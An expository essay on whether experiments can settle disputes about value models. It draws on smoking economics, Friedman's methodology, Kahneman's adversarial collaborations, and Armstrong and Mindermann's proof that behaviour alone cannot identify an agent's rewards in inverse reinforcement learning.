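# Whether experiments can settle disagreements about how to model values

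## What a value model is and how people come to disagree about one

A value model describes what an agent values and should imply something observable. The agent may be a person, a public or a machine, and the description may be a set of equations or an informal remark such as "he only cares about money". Economists build value models to forecast demand and set taxes. Machine learning researchers build them so that software can use a person's past choices to select what to offer her next. One branch of this research, inverse reinforcement learning, infers an agent's objective from its actions. In both fields, people who study the same agent often build different models, and they do not always agree on what evidence would decide between those models.

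A smoker may say she wants to quit, buy cigarettes every day, and report enjoying them. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) used the similar case of someone who smokes daily while wishing to quit to warn that a model can predict a person's behaviour well and still miss what she values.

Her case is not unusual. *Adult Smoking Cessation* reports that in the 2022 US National Health Interview Survey, 67.7% of adult smokers wanted to quit and 53.3% had tried in the past year, but only 8.8% had recently quit. *Tobacco smoking*, a research review, reports that around half of smokers give enjoyment as a reason for smoking.

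### Three models of one smoker

A reasonable person could hold any of these:

- She values smoking. The pleasure is worth the money and the risk to her, and her talk of quitting expresses only a wish that the risk were smaller.
- She values quitting and is weak-willed. On reflection she ranks a life without cigarettes higher, and at the counter she gives in.
- She has no settled preference. Different settings bring out different rankings, and there is no further ranking behind them that is the real one.

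In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, the economists Becker and Murphy (1988) gave a mathematical version of the view that a smoker values smoking. Their smoker looks ahead and has stable tastes. Each cigarette adds to a stock of past smoking, and a larger stock makes her want the next cigarette more but lowers the satisfaction she gets from any given amount of smoking. She knows this, and she counts the money value of the later harm as part of the price. She buys because the cigarette is worth that full price to her. Becker and Murphy mention the rival view that an addict's preferences shift with his mood, but they reject it and claim that even strong addictions are usually rational in their sense.

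*Is Addiction “Rational”?* (Gruber and Köszegi, 2001) keeps most of this model but changes how the smoker weighs time, so that a weak-willed smoker can be modeled equally exactly. She multiplies the value of everything in the future by an extra discount factor β, between 0 and 1. When she thinks about next month, the discount applies to both the cigarette and the harm that follows it, so it doesn't affect how she weighs one against the other, and she plans to abstain. When next month arrives, the cigarette is no longer discounted but the later harm still is, so she smokes.

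The idea that she has no settled preference is less precise. Gruber and Köszegi's mathematics comes close to it at one point, where they treat a smoker who foresees her own weakness as a series of selves, each playing a game against the next. But they still take a view on which costs count as costs to her. Someone who takes the series of selves literally could answer that her choice at the counter represents her just as well as her survey answers do.

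### Why a value model needs a choice rule

None of these models predicts anything on its own. "She values quitting" is compatible with her buying a pack today and with her walking past the shop. A prediction also requires a choice rule, which is the assumed link from values to behaviour, including errors and biases. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this link a behavioural model and point out that any method for inferring goals from actions has to assume one.

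An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice rule matters. Suppose a cigarette gives her 4 units of pleasure now and some harm later. Under the rule, she multiplies anything in the future by β and buys if the pleasure then exceeds the harm.

| Her values | Later harm, as she values it | β | At the counter | Planning a week ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smoking is worth it | 3 | 1 | 4 − 3 = 1, buys | 4 − 3 = 1, plans to buy |
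| Quitting is better, weak will | 6 | 0.6 | 4 − 3.6 = 0.4, buys | 0.6 × (4 − 6) = −1.2, plans to abstain |
| Quitting is better, firm will | 6 | 1 | 4 − 6 = −2, abstains | 4 − 6 = −2, plans to abstain |

A smoker who gives little weight to the harm and a weak-willed smoker who gives it a lot of weight both buy cigarettes. If the second smoker were no longer weak-willed but kept the same values, she would stop buying them.

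Real people are less regular than this, so most choice rules add noise. Evans and colleagues use a common rule, softmax, under which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. If not buying has value 0 and buying has net value d, the probability that she buys is 1/(1 + e^(−αd)), where α measures how reliably she acts on the difference. At α = 0 she buys half the time, and when α is large she nearly always takes the better option. She buys on about 95 days in 100 if d = 1 and α = 3, and also if d = 0.4 and α = 7.5.

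A model in which the smoker has no settled preference needs a different sort of rule, one that links settings to rankings. For example, the rule could be that whatever the setting brings to mind determines her ranking. Seeing a pack makes her think of pleasure, and a question about her health makes her think of quitting. This rule predicts that her stated wish to quit will change with the wording and timing of the question. Without a rule of this kind, the model fits anything she could do.

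An observable is anything that someone can record and use as evidence about values. In the example, the observables are her purchases, statements, ratings of enjoyment, and attempts to stop.

A value effect is the difference that a person's values make to an observable. If two women who smoke have the same income, the same dependence on nicotine and the same corner shop, but only one wants to quit, any extra attempts she makes to stop are a value effect. Such an effect can appear in one observable and not in another. *Tobacco smoking* summarises work by Fidler and West, who found that smokers who report enjoying smoking are less likely to try to stop, but no less likely to succeed if they try. These are correlations in survey data, and reported enjoyment may be a poor measure of what a smoker values. If it is a reasonable measure, someone who looked only at success rates would wrongly conclude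 that values make no difference.

A value model is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would distinguish it from every rival that differs in a way that matters. Purchases at a steady price cannot distinguish the two smokers who buy on 95 days in 100, however long the record. Doubling the pleasure and the harm while halving α leaves every probability unchanged, so a smoker's choices cannot reveal the unit in which she values things, but nobody needs to know it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) treats ambiguity as harmless when every model that fits the data leads to the same outcome for the intended use. A shopkeeper deciding how many packs to stock can ignore the difference between the two smokers, but a doctor deciding whether to offer help cannot, and would do better to ask about their plans.

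### Four kinds of dispute

People who argue about the smoker may be arguing about quite different things.

People may disagree about which model better predicts a given observable, such as whether a smoker cuts down when her state announces a tax rise that is still months away. Gruber and Köszegi tested this with roughly four million American birth records a year from 1989 to 1996, which included how much new mothers reported smoking. Smoking fell after states enacted tax increases but before the increases took effect. This is strong evidence against a model in which smokers ignore the future. It does not distinguish Becker and Murphy's smoker from the weak-willed one, because both cut down in advance, and Gruber and Köszegi could not find a sharp test on such data that would. They thought other behaviour was more informative. In one study of quitting, subjects tore up a dollar bill for every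 cigarette above their daily limit. A smoker who knows she is weak-willed has a use for such a device, which a smoker whose plans are consistent over time generally doesn't need.

People may disagree about which observable to use: what a smoker buys, what she says, or how she feels. *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke* reports that 71.5% of the 1,331 current smokers in a 2014 national survey regretted having started, a considered judgement that conflicts with their purchases. According to *'The smoking toolkit study'*, ex-smokers in England overwhelmingly report being happier than when they smoked, but they managed to stop, and she might not feel as they do. Statements can also be poor forecasts. Gruber and Köszegi cite figures on American high-school seniors who smoked more than a pack a day: five years later, 72% of those who had expected to be smoking still smoked, against 74% of those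 who had expected not to be. Some people will conclude that what smokers say is worthless as evidence, while others will answer that wanting to quit was never a prediction of quitting.

Even two records of what looks like the same behaviour can diverge. After a cigarette tax was announced but before it took effect, the mothers smoked less while wholesalers sold more cigarettes, presumably because buyers were stocking up at the old price.

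The dispute may also be over what the word "values" refers to. People who accept the whole record of what she buys, says and feels may still disagree about whether her values are the things she chooses, the things she would endorse on reflection, or the things that please her. More data of the same sort will not settle a difference in how they use the word, and some philosophers think that certain concepts are contested by nature. Research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, often skips the question. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers in that field and found that most do not define values and use "preferences" as a stand-in. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) defines values as "systematic preferences", which is deliberately wider than the everyday moral sense of the word,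 which concerns how to treat other people. A habit as regular as hers could count as a value under that definition, but hardly in the moral sense.

Finally, people may disagree about what someone ought to value, such as whether she ought to care more about her health than about the pleasure of smoking. This question can remain open even when the others are settled. *Why Don’t More Smokers Switch to Using E-Cigarettes* describes a survey of 650 smokers in contact with Forest, a British group that campaigns on smokers' behalf. Of these, 95% gave enjoyment as their reason for smoking and 77% saw themselves smoking well into the future. Because of how the researchers reached them, their answers can't be generalized to all smokers. But for many of them, purchases, statements and feelings all seem to favor smoking, and people can still disagree about whether they ought to care more about their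 health.

### Facts about values

The difference between that last kind of dispute and a dispute about predictions is what philosophers call the fact–value distinction. A statement of fact describes how things are, and observation can count for or against it. A statement of value calls something good or bad, or tells someone what she ought to do. David Hume gave the classic account of the gap between them in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his eighteenth-century *Treatise of Human Nature*. He observed that writers on morality begin with claims about what is and is not, then suddenly switch to claims about what ought to be, without explaining how the one follows from the other. Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* gives the usual modern reading, which is that nobody can deduce a moral conclusion from premises that contain no moral words.

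"Smoking will probably shorten her life" does not by itself imply "she ought to stop". That conclusion needs another premise containing an "ought", perhaps that she ought to do what keeps her alive longer. The same goes for policy. Gruber and Köszegi estimate that smokers impose costs on themselves of around $30 a pack, and that in their model the best tax is at least a dollar a pack higher than in Becker and Murphy's. The cost estimate is a factual claim, though a shaky one, but the tax follows from it only if governments ought to protect people from costs they impose on themselves.

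"She values quitting" is a claim about her, and it differs from "she ought to quit". A tobacco executive could regretfully accept it and a doctor could regretfully deny it, since neither has to approve of quitting to have a view on whether she values it. Hume's account of moral judgement leaves room for this. He wrote that if you look at a wilful murder, you will not find the vice in the act. You find it when you look into your own breast and meet a feeling of disapproval, which "is a matter of fact" that "lies in yourself, not in the object". Whether or not this is right about vice, it puts valuing among the facts about the person who does it. On its face, then, a claim about what someone values is true or false like any other claim about her. But some descriptions of her already contain a judgement about what she values. Someone who calls her "weak-willed", for example, has already decided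 that buying cigarettes is the mistake and that the wish to quit reflects what she really values.

One position is that people who disagree about a value model should find where their models predict different observations, then settle the disagreement by experiment. A second is that behaviour alone cannot reveal values, because many combinations of values and choice rules fit the same acts. A third is that people who measure values choose what the word "values" means for some purpose rather than discovering its meaning. A fourth is that experience can test even judgements about what people ought to value, since people can live by those judgements and see how that goes.

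## The case that experiment can settle these disputes

The best-known argument for settling such disputes by evidence is about economic policy. In his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Milton Friedman separated positive economics, which predicts what will happen when circumstances change, from normative economics, which concerns what ought to happen. He claimed that disinterested citizens in the West, and especially in the United States, disagree about economic policy mostly because they predict different consequences. He thought better economics could in principle remove those differences, but not differences in basic values, about which "men can ultimately only fight".

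Friedman's example was the minimum wage. He thought supporters and opponents both want everyone to earn a living wage. Supporters predict that a legal minimum will reduce poverty, because it will raise low pay without pushing a comparable number of people out of work or into worse jobs. Opponents predict that the lost jobs will outweigh the higher pay and poverty will rise. If economists could establish who was right, the two camps might still differ over the law's political or social effects, but he expected them to come much closer to agreement. He took the same view of disputes over tariffs, price controls and trade unions.

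Friedman adds that this is itself a factual claim, which evidence could overturn. He supports it with examples but doesn't count how many disagreements are of this kind. The philosopher Sina Badiei, in *The Relationship Between Normative and Positive Economics in Keynes, Friedman and Popper*, argues that the claim goes beyond what Friedman's arguments support. "Living wage" is too vague for anyone to check whether people agree on it, and when Friedman wrote, Marxist parties across the Western world wanted to abolish wages. Predictions help people choose the means to a goal, so they can end a disagreement only among people who already share the goal. For everyone else, Friedman leaves fighting as the only outcome, and Badiei thinks this is because Friedman offers no method for arguing about goals.

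The objection about the Marxist parties is weak, since Friedman was mainly thinking of the United States and said only that most disagreements were about predictions. The vagueness is a more serious problem. Two supporters of a living wage could agree that a particular minimum wage would raise the pay of 500 people and put 20 people out of work, and still disagree about whether the law is worth having.

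It is also unclear whether people's predictions shape their policy preferences or the reverse. Friedman himself remarks that laymen and experts are both tempted to shape their factual conclusions to fit what they already want. If some opponents of the minimum wage predict job losses because they dislike the law, better predictions would remove their stated reason without resolving the disagreement.

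Someone who wants to test value models can still accept much of this criticism, because people don't need to share a goal to agree on whether a smoker values quitting.

### The same view in AI alignment

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, make a similar case for research on AI. They consider a system that learns people's values by asking them many questions. People answer imperfectly because they have biases, lack relevant knowledge and can only think for so long. Asking "Do you prefer A or B?" may produce worse answers than asking the same question in light of a particular argument. Irving and Askell hold that many of these uncertainties are about human psychology and that only experiment can resolve them.

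Irving and Askell were especially interested in debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge decides which of them gave the more truthful and useful information. The hope is that honest arguments will win, but that depends on the judge. Debate will lead her to better answers than she could have reached alone if she corrects her biases when a debater points them out, but it may lead her to worse ones if she enjoys hearing them confirmed. Irving and Askell suspect that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and harms those below it. Nobody can work out from first principles which side of the threshold real people are on. Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people would play the debaters as well as the judge, so that the research didn't have to wait for machine learning to advance beyond what it could do in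 2019.

Irving and Askell divide alignment into finding a satisfactory definition of human values, gathering data that fit the definition, and building algorithms that learn from the data. They are uncertain about all three, and their claim for experiments is mostly limited to gathering the data. They roughly define values as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, corrected by reflection and allowing for differences between groups. They doubt that ideal reflection has a well-defined result for real people, and they expect people to keep disagreeing even after it. An experimenter can count how often judges get a debate right when the question has a known answer, but for a question such as whether a dying patient should refuse treatment, someone must first say what a better answer would be.

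*Grounding value learning in evolutionary psychology*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, also proposes taking the definition from science. It calls for an established theory that explains what humans value and why, ideally including a "theory of errors" about when they are wrong. A historical argument supports this hope. Scientists learned to study, and then answered, a number of questions that philosophers used to discuss, and philosophers gradually lost interest in them. Science may eventually answer questions about human values too, but its success with some questions does not guarantee success with the rest. Presumably the questions that moved to science were those for which somebody found a measurement that the disputants could accept, and it is uncertain whether there is one for values.

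### The argument in steps

Stated generally, the argument for experiment goes like this:

1. Rival value models differ in content.
2. The difference shows in some observable.
3. Someone can record that observable.
4. The side whose prediction fails then has reason to give way.

A test can be decisive only if the two sides accept the same observable as evidence, make different predictions about it, share auxiliary assumptions, and agree in advance on what result would settle the dispute. All of these conditions hold in some disputes but not in others.

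Models that sound different may have the same content, for example when they differ only in the units they use to measure the smoker's values. If one side uses "values" to mean what she buys and the other uses it to mean what she would endorse on reflection, both can be right, and an experiment can't settle their dispute until they agree on what to measure. *Keep your enemies close*, a paper on the methods of behavioural science, warns that researchers can choose operational definitions (the concrete measures that stand in for abstract ideas) that protect their favourite theories from rejection.

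Some observables can be measured only in principle. Irving and Askell's ideal is the answer a person would give with all the knowledge in the world and unlimited time to think, which nobody can record. A researcher can record what a smoker says after an hour with a doctor, but both sides of a dispute then have to accept this as a fair substitute.

Even with an agreed observable, the models may predict the same thing, as Becker and Murphy's smoker and the weak-willed smoker did when both cut down ahead of a tax rise. An invented example shows how much changes when the predictions diverge. Researchers offer 20 smokers a contract under which they forfeit money for every cigarette. If these smokers are weak-willed and know it, each has a 40% chance of signing. If they simply value smoking, each has a 5% chance, from confusion or politeness. Eight sign. The likelihood ratio, which is how many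 times more probable this result is on the weak-will model, is

(0.40 / 0.05)⁸ × (0.60 / 0.95)¹² ≈ 68,000.

Under Bayes's rule, each observer should multiply her odds by this number. Someone who started out 1,000 to 1 against the weak-will model should end up about 68 to 1 in favour of it. If both models had given a 40% chance, the ratio would have been 1, and nobody's odds would have changed however many smokers were studied.

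The 5% depends not only on the model but also on an auxiliary assumption, which is an extra assumption needed to draw a prediction from a model. Here, the assumption is that people who value smoking have little other reason to sign. After seeing the result, a defender of that model could claim that the smokers signed to please the researchers and raise the figure to 40%. The ratio would then drop to 1, and the result would favor neither model. If nobody had signed, the other side could just as easily have claimed that weak-willed smokers don't foresee their own weakness and so see no use for a contract. Either side can rescue its model this way unless they agree on such assumptions beforehand.

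Friedman knew that evidence can rule out some explanations but will never leave only one. If a new tax raises a price by exactly the amount of the tax, the market may be competitive with a flat supply curve, or it may be a monopoly facing demand of just the right shape, and so on indefinitely. He also thought that economists can seldom run controlled experiments, so unsuccessful hypotheses are "seldom downed for good". Settling a dispute between two named models doesn't require ruling out every alternative, since the parties only need to find out which model does better. But they do have to keep their models fixed once the data are in.

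### Adversarial collaboration

It is hard to get people to agree in advance on what a result would show and then stand by it. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes trying this with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, when they disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment, and she would agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When that result came in, she would find an explanation that fitted her view within minutes. When she designed an experiment against his theory, he did the same. Explaining a surprising result is much easier once you know it than beforehand, an advantage Kahneman called the "15 IQ point benefit". People therefore agree to tests in good faith and then conclude that the test proved nothing.

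An adversarial collaboration is a study that opponents design together, having agreed beforehand what result would count against each. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, published a protocol for it. They believed that the method was new, but in an *Erratum* they credited Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke, who had done something similar in 1988. The main steps of the protocol are:

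1. If the differences are deep, the opponents pick an arbiter they both trust, who referees disagreements and collects the data.
2. They agree on the details of a first study. Each looks for results that would change his mind at least to some extent, and explains how he would interpret results he doesn't expect. The arbiter writes this down.
3. They accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more experiment.
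4. They publish a single article. If they still disagree, each writes his own discussion, at a length the arbiter controls. The arbiter also keeps the data and may publish with only one side if the other pulls out.

Later versions of adversarial collaboration place more emphasis on defining the disagreement. The Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania asks each side to describe the other's position in terms the other finds fair. Clark (2022), in advice to nutrition researchers, recommends refining the definition of the disagreement until everyone accepts it, then preregistering the plans by putting them on public record before collecting data.

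Mellers and colleagues developed their protocol during a dispute about judgements of probability, and their paper records each side's predictions and reactions to being wrong. In experiments by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Most thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This is an error, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. It persisted when different groups estimated how many women like Linda fitted each description. Ralph Hertwig suspected that some participants took "bank tellers and active feminists" to include everyone in either group, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". He predicted that the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" would remove the error. Kahneman accepted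 the wording and predicted that the error would remain.

Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. The table gives the average estimates out of 100 women like Linda. The error is present if the estimate for "and" or "and are" is clearly higher than the estimate for bank tellers.

| Experiment | Other descriptions to judge | Bank tellers | "and" | "and are" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
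| First study | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Hertwig's proposal | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Kahneman's proposal | Five | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

Hertwig's prediction failed in the first study. He then proposed a second experiment, in which the error disappeared with his wording, a result Kahneman called a complete surprise. The error returned when participants also had to judge five other descriptions. None of the three had anticipated this pattern. Kahneman concluded that the ambiguity of "and" explained nothing, and that people think more analytically when they judge one description on its own. Hertwig concluded that experimenters can make the error appear or disappear by choosing what else people have to judge, and he still thought ambiguity explained the second experiment. But he conceded that ambiguity was only one factor, and Kahneman conceded that people override the intuition behind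 the error under some conditions.

A later team preregistered its plans and repeated the comparison with 1,032 participants. The title of its paper, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias, when it occurs*, supports Kahneman on the original question. So the collaboration narrowed the dispute, and narrowing it further took another study by a different team.

### Weaknesses of the procedure

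Kahneman does not expect adversarial collaborations to change many minds. The Templeton Foundation is paying 20 million dollars for five large ones on theories of consciousness, with neutral laboratories collecting the data. The adversaries have to promise to take unwelcome results seriously, but he predicts they will break that promise. Kahneman himself publicly retracted a chapter of his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* after other researchers discredited the studies behind it, then noticed that his view of how the mind works had not changed at all.

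Many disputes never reach a result. Kahneman once suggested a collaboration to two former friends who had attacked his work, but they refused, one of them saying that a controversy would be more interesting. Some projects collapse during planning because no design will satisfy everybody. Other disagreements about method continue after planning. Kahneman admits that he only takes challenges seriously if the experiments are done his way, preferably with different groups judging different items. The Linda experiments used this design, and Hertwig wrote in his part of the discussion that such designs are "strange animals" that can lead to absurd inferences.

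There is also little evidence that adversarial collaboration works better than the alternatives. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, describes its promise as "almost entirely theoretical".

Kahneman has two good replies. First, researchers tend to pick experiments they expect to support them, often without noticing, while an adversary pushes for experiments likely to prove them wrong. In all three of his empirical collaborations, the results were messy and both sides had predicted wrongly, which he came to see as useful. Second, the adversaries don't have to be the ones who change their minds. The researchers behind the discredited studies never conceded, but graduate students learned not to bet their careers on that line of work.

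On this account, "settling" a dispute means people without a stake in it stop taking one side seriously. This is a reasonable standard for psychology, but it may be harder to meet in disputes about values, where fewer people are neutral. Friedman's claim was about disinterested citizens, but most people have some stake in what happens to wages or in what cigarettes should cost.

### What argument has to do first

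Someone still has to work out in the abstract what each model predicts. Friedman emphasized evidence, but for this step he relied on logic and mathematics, which can show whether two supposedly different hypotheses are equivalent or "wherein the differences lie".

*Is there loss aversion in buying?* describes one such dispute, about how people value money. Two groups of researchers, one of them including Kahneman, had each run an experiment that counted against the standard theory of consumer choice. Both results suggested that people judge an outcome by comparing it with a reference point, but they supported slightly different versions of this idea. The groups disagreed about whether people experience spending money as a loss or as a gain they have passed up. The difference matters because people seem to give losses more weight than equal gains.

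Whether someone experiences spending as a loss or as a gain passed up affects how much she will pay for things, so researchers can test it with prices. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that gaining a mug is worth as much to her as gaining $6, and that losses count double. If she experiences spending as a loss, she will pay at most $3 for the mug, because losing $3 feels as bad as gaining $6 feels good. If she experiences it as a gain passed up, she will pay up to $6. Now offer her a free choice between the mug and some cash. Neither is a loss, so on both models she takes the mug unless the cash is more than $6. A researcher can therefore compare the most she would pay for the mug with the amount of cash she would need to choose it over a free mug. If the two are equal, she treats spending as a gain passed up, and if she would pay less, she treats it as a loss. Her selling price for a mug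 she already owned would not distinguish the models, because it is $12 under both.

The two groups ran a joint experiment on the question. In *Testing competing models of loss aversion* (2005), Bateman, Kahneman and colleagues report results "broadly consistent" with the view that people experience spending as a loss. In the abstract of a 2003 version, they had conceded that the results did not decisively resolve the dispute. The experiment was still progress, because the groups found an observable they both accepted and evidence that favoured one answer.

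Kahneman and Robert Sugden, who both helped write that study, also argued by email about whether people have "true" preferences. Kahneman had supported policies meant to help people act on such preferences, but he had earlier rejected the economist Charles Plott's similar idea that people discover their underlying preferences. Sugden reports that they debated whether these two positions were consistent. No experiment on what people will pay for a mug could have answered that question, because it is a question of logic.

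## The case that behaviour alone cannot reveal values

An experiment can separate two value models only if they predict different observations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that any reward function can fit everything a person does if it is paired with a suitable choice rule. An observer who assumes nothing about how the person's values produce behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward function.

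Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's task as easy as possible by assuming he already knows the person's policy π, the action she takes in every situation she could face. Watching her for longer would teach him nothing. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A choice rule p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all her good sense, errors and biases. A pair (p, R) explains her behaviour if p(R) = π, and the observer has to find the right pair.

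### Every reward function fits

The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some choice rule p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof, which Armstrong and Mindermann call trivial, is to let p be the rule that returns π whatever reward function it receives, so p(R) = π.

Nobody believes that a person would behave identically whatever she wanted. But the observer can reject a rule that implies this only by assuming something about how behaviour depends on values, and he was trying to do without such assumptions.

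Suppose a woman always takes cake when a café offers her cake or fruit. With invented numbers, all of these pairs predict that she takes the cake:

| Choice rule | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | What she is like |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes the option with the higher reward | 0.8 | 0.3 | Likes both, prefers cake |
| Counts only half of any later harm | 0.1 (0.8 now, −0.7 later) | 0.3 | Better off with fruit, but gives in to cake |
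| Takes cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Values nothing |
| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Values doing whatever she does |
| Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | Hates whatever she does |
| Takes the option with the lower reward | −0.8 | −0.3 | Dislikes both, and picks the one she dislikes more |

People really do argue about whether someone prefers cake or gives in to it. The next three rows are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs, and they can be built for any policy:

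- (p_π, 0) combines a rule that returns π regardless of the reward function with a reward of zero for everything.
- (p_g, R_π) combines a greedy rule, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else.
- (−p_g, −R_π) combines a rule that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward with a reward function that gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else.

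When there is only one choice to explain, R_π looks like an ordinary liking for cake. Over a whole life, it also rewards her mistakes. If she misreads a timetable and misses her train, R_π assigns 1 to missing the train because that is what she did, so a program that took R_π to be her goal would help her miss it again.

The last row is the negation of the first. For any choice rule p, define −p as the rule that does with R what p would do with −R, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π. So if any pair (p, R) explains her behaviour, (−p, −R) explains it just as well, but with her likes and dislikes reversed.

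### Why more observations don't help

Researchers already knew that behaviour leaves some ambiguity about rewards. For example, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. Observing an optimal agent in enough different environments can remove some other ambiguities. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity remains, because their proof holds however many situations the policy covers.

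For example, suppose the café puts a £5 note next to the fruit and the woman switches to fruit. If she takes the option with the higher reward, the fruit and the money together might be worth 0.9 to her. Under the negated pair, they are worth −0.9, and she takes them because that is now the lower reward. The negated pair will match the original in this way for every new observation.

Varied observations become much more useful once the observer has fixed a choice rule. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) covers the case where he assumes a version of softmax that takes future rewards into account. It gives a theorem that behaviour then identifies the reward function up to a "potential", meaning any function Φ that assigns a number to each situation. If r explains the behaviour, so does

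r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)],

where s is the current situation, s′ is the next one, E is the average over what might happen, and γ is an ordinary discount factor. At each step the agent receives Φ for where she is and pays the discounted Φ of where she goes next. Over time these payments cancel, except for the first, and she can't affect that one because she doesn't choose where she starts. Her choices are therefore the same under r and r′, however much data the observer collects.

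Different actions can still be optimal under the two reward functions in an environment where the same actions have different consequences. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that the learned reward function will transfer to new environments if the agent acts in environments where its actions have sufficiently different consequences (technically, where the transition matrices are linearly independent). This holds even if the data never fully identify the reward function.

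Other recent work also aims for something weaker than the exact reward function. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that exact recovery from one fixed pair of players' policies is impossible when a certain system of linear equations has no unique solution. It instead looks for a reward function that leads to approximately the same best responses, assuming that some of the players are approximately optimal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the question from an agent's rewards to its whole model of the world. It works out which actions the agent might take given everything the observer can't determine, rather than looking for the one correct model.

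These results are consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the theorem is about an observer who assumes nothing about rationality, while the results on recovering rewards depend on an assumption about it.

### Why simple explanations don't help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that a preference for simpler explanations cannot rule out the strange pairs, however contrived they seem. Appealing to simplicity is the obvious response, because scientists routinely use it to choose between theories that fit the same data.

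They measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. A program that produces a pair explaining the woman can also produce her policy by applying p to R, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a program that produces the policy needs only a few more instructions to build any of the degenerate pairs, so these pairs are about as simple as an explanation of her can be.

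Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest program for her policy has 1,000,000 bits and the extra instructions take 50. The pair in which she values nothing then needs at most 1,000,050 bits. A pair that most people would find reasonable must also specify how strong each of her biases is in each situation. If this takes another 20,000 bits, an observer who halves the prior probability for each extra bit will favour the degenerate pair by a factor of at least 2^19,950.

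Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the reasonable pair needs these extra bits, and they give three arguments for it. First, human biases are intricate. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affect what they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgements about what is rational differ between cultures and individuals, and even the order of the questions affects how people assess their own values, so the policy alone doesn't seem to determine what counts as a bias. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour and have not found one.

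A critic on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, argued that this isn't enough, because the reasonable pair could be very complex and still be the simplest way to produce the policy. If the woman's behaviour comes from applying a certain choice rule to certain values, the shortest program for it might contain both, and the reasonable pair in the example above would then need only about 1,000,000 bits. The critic added that, by similar reasoning, physicists could not find the laws of nature, since "there are no laws and all these events simply happen" is also a degenerate explanation. Armstrong replied that physicists are trying to predict events, which is like predicting the policy, but that dividing the policy into values and a choice rule is a further step that unlimited data would not make possible.

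The critic is right that the three arguments leave the conjecture open. But the negated pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false, because (−p, −R) and (p, R) differ in length by only a few bits. In physics, negating a theory twice makes no difference because the predictions stay the same. But someone who wants to help the woman will act on R alone, and he will harm her if he has its sign wrong.

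The argument also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the reasonable pair is the single symbol 0 and every rival takes a million pages. The length of the shortest program for a given pair differs between any two languages by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as negating a pair or building R_π from π are short. They admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. A reviewer for the machine learning conference NIPS (2018) complained that a similar constant in the submitted version had no upper bound, and that the result would mean little if it were large. This is a fair criticism of the formal statement, but it doesn't help an observer much, because he can't pick a language for making the reasonable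 pair short without first deciding which pair is reasonable.

Other measures of simplicity do no better. If running time also counts as complexity, the pair in which she values nothing is still among the simplest, because its choice rule never has to evaluate the rewards. Limiting only the complexity of R still allows that pair, since its reward function is zero, and limiting only the complexity of p still allows the greedy pairs, since their choice rules are among the simplest possible.

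### What the ignorance could cost

Suppose a program orders dessert for the woman without knowing her reward function. Its regret is the difference between the reward she would have got from the best possible policy and the reward she gets from the program's policy:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V^π(R).

The regret of a program's policy π under a reward function R is V*(R) − V^π(R), where V^π(R) is the total reward a person can expect from π and V*(R) is the most that any policy could give her. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. For any policy the program follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

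The dessert example shows why the bound is half the largest possible regret. The largest possible regret here is 2, when the program orders something worth −1 and the alternative was worth 1. If the program orders cake with probability q, its expected regret is 2q if she hates cake and loves fruit, and 2(1 − q) if she loves cake and hates fruit. At least one of these is always 1 or more, and the program can keep both to 1 only by tossing a fair coin. Pairing a reward function with its negative in the same way proves the general bound.

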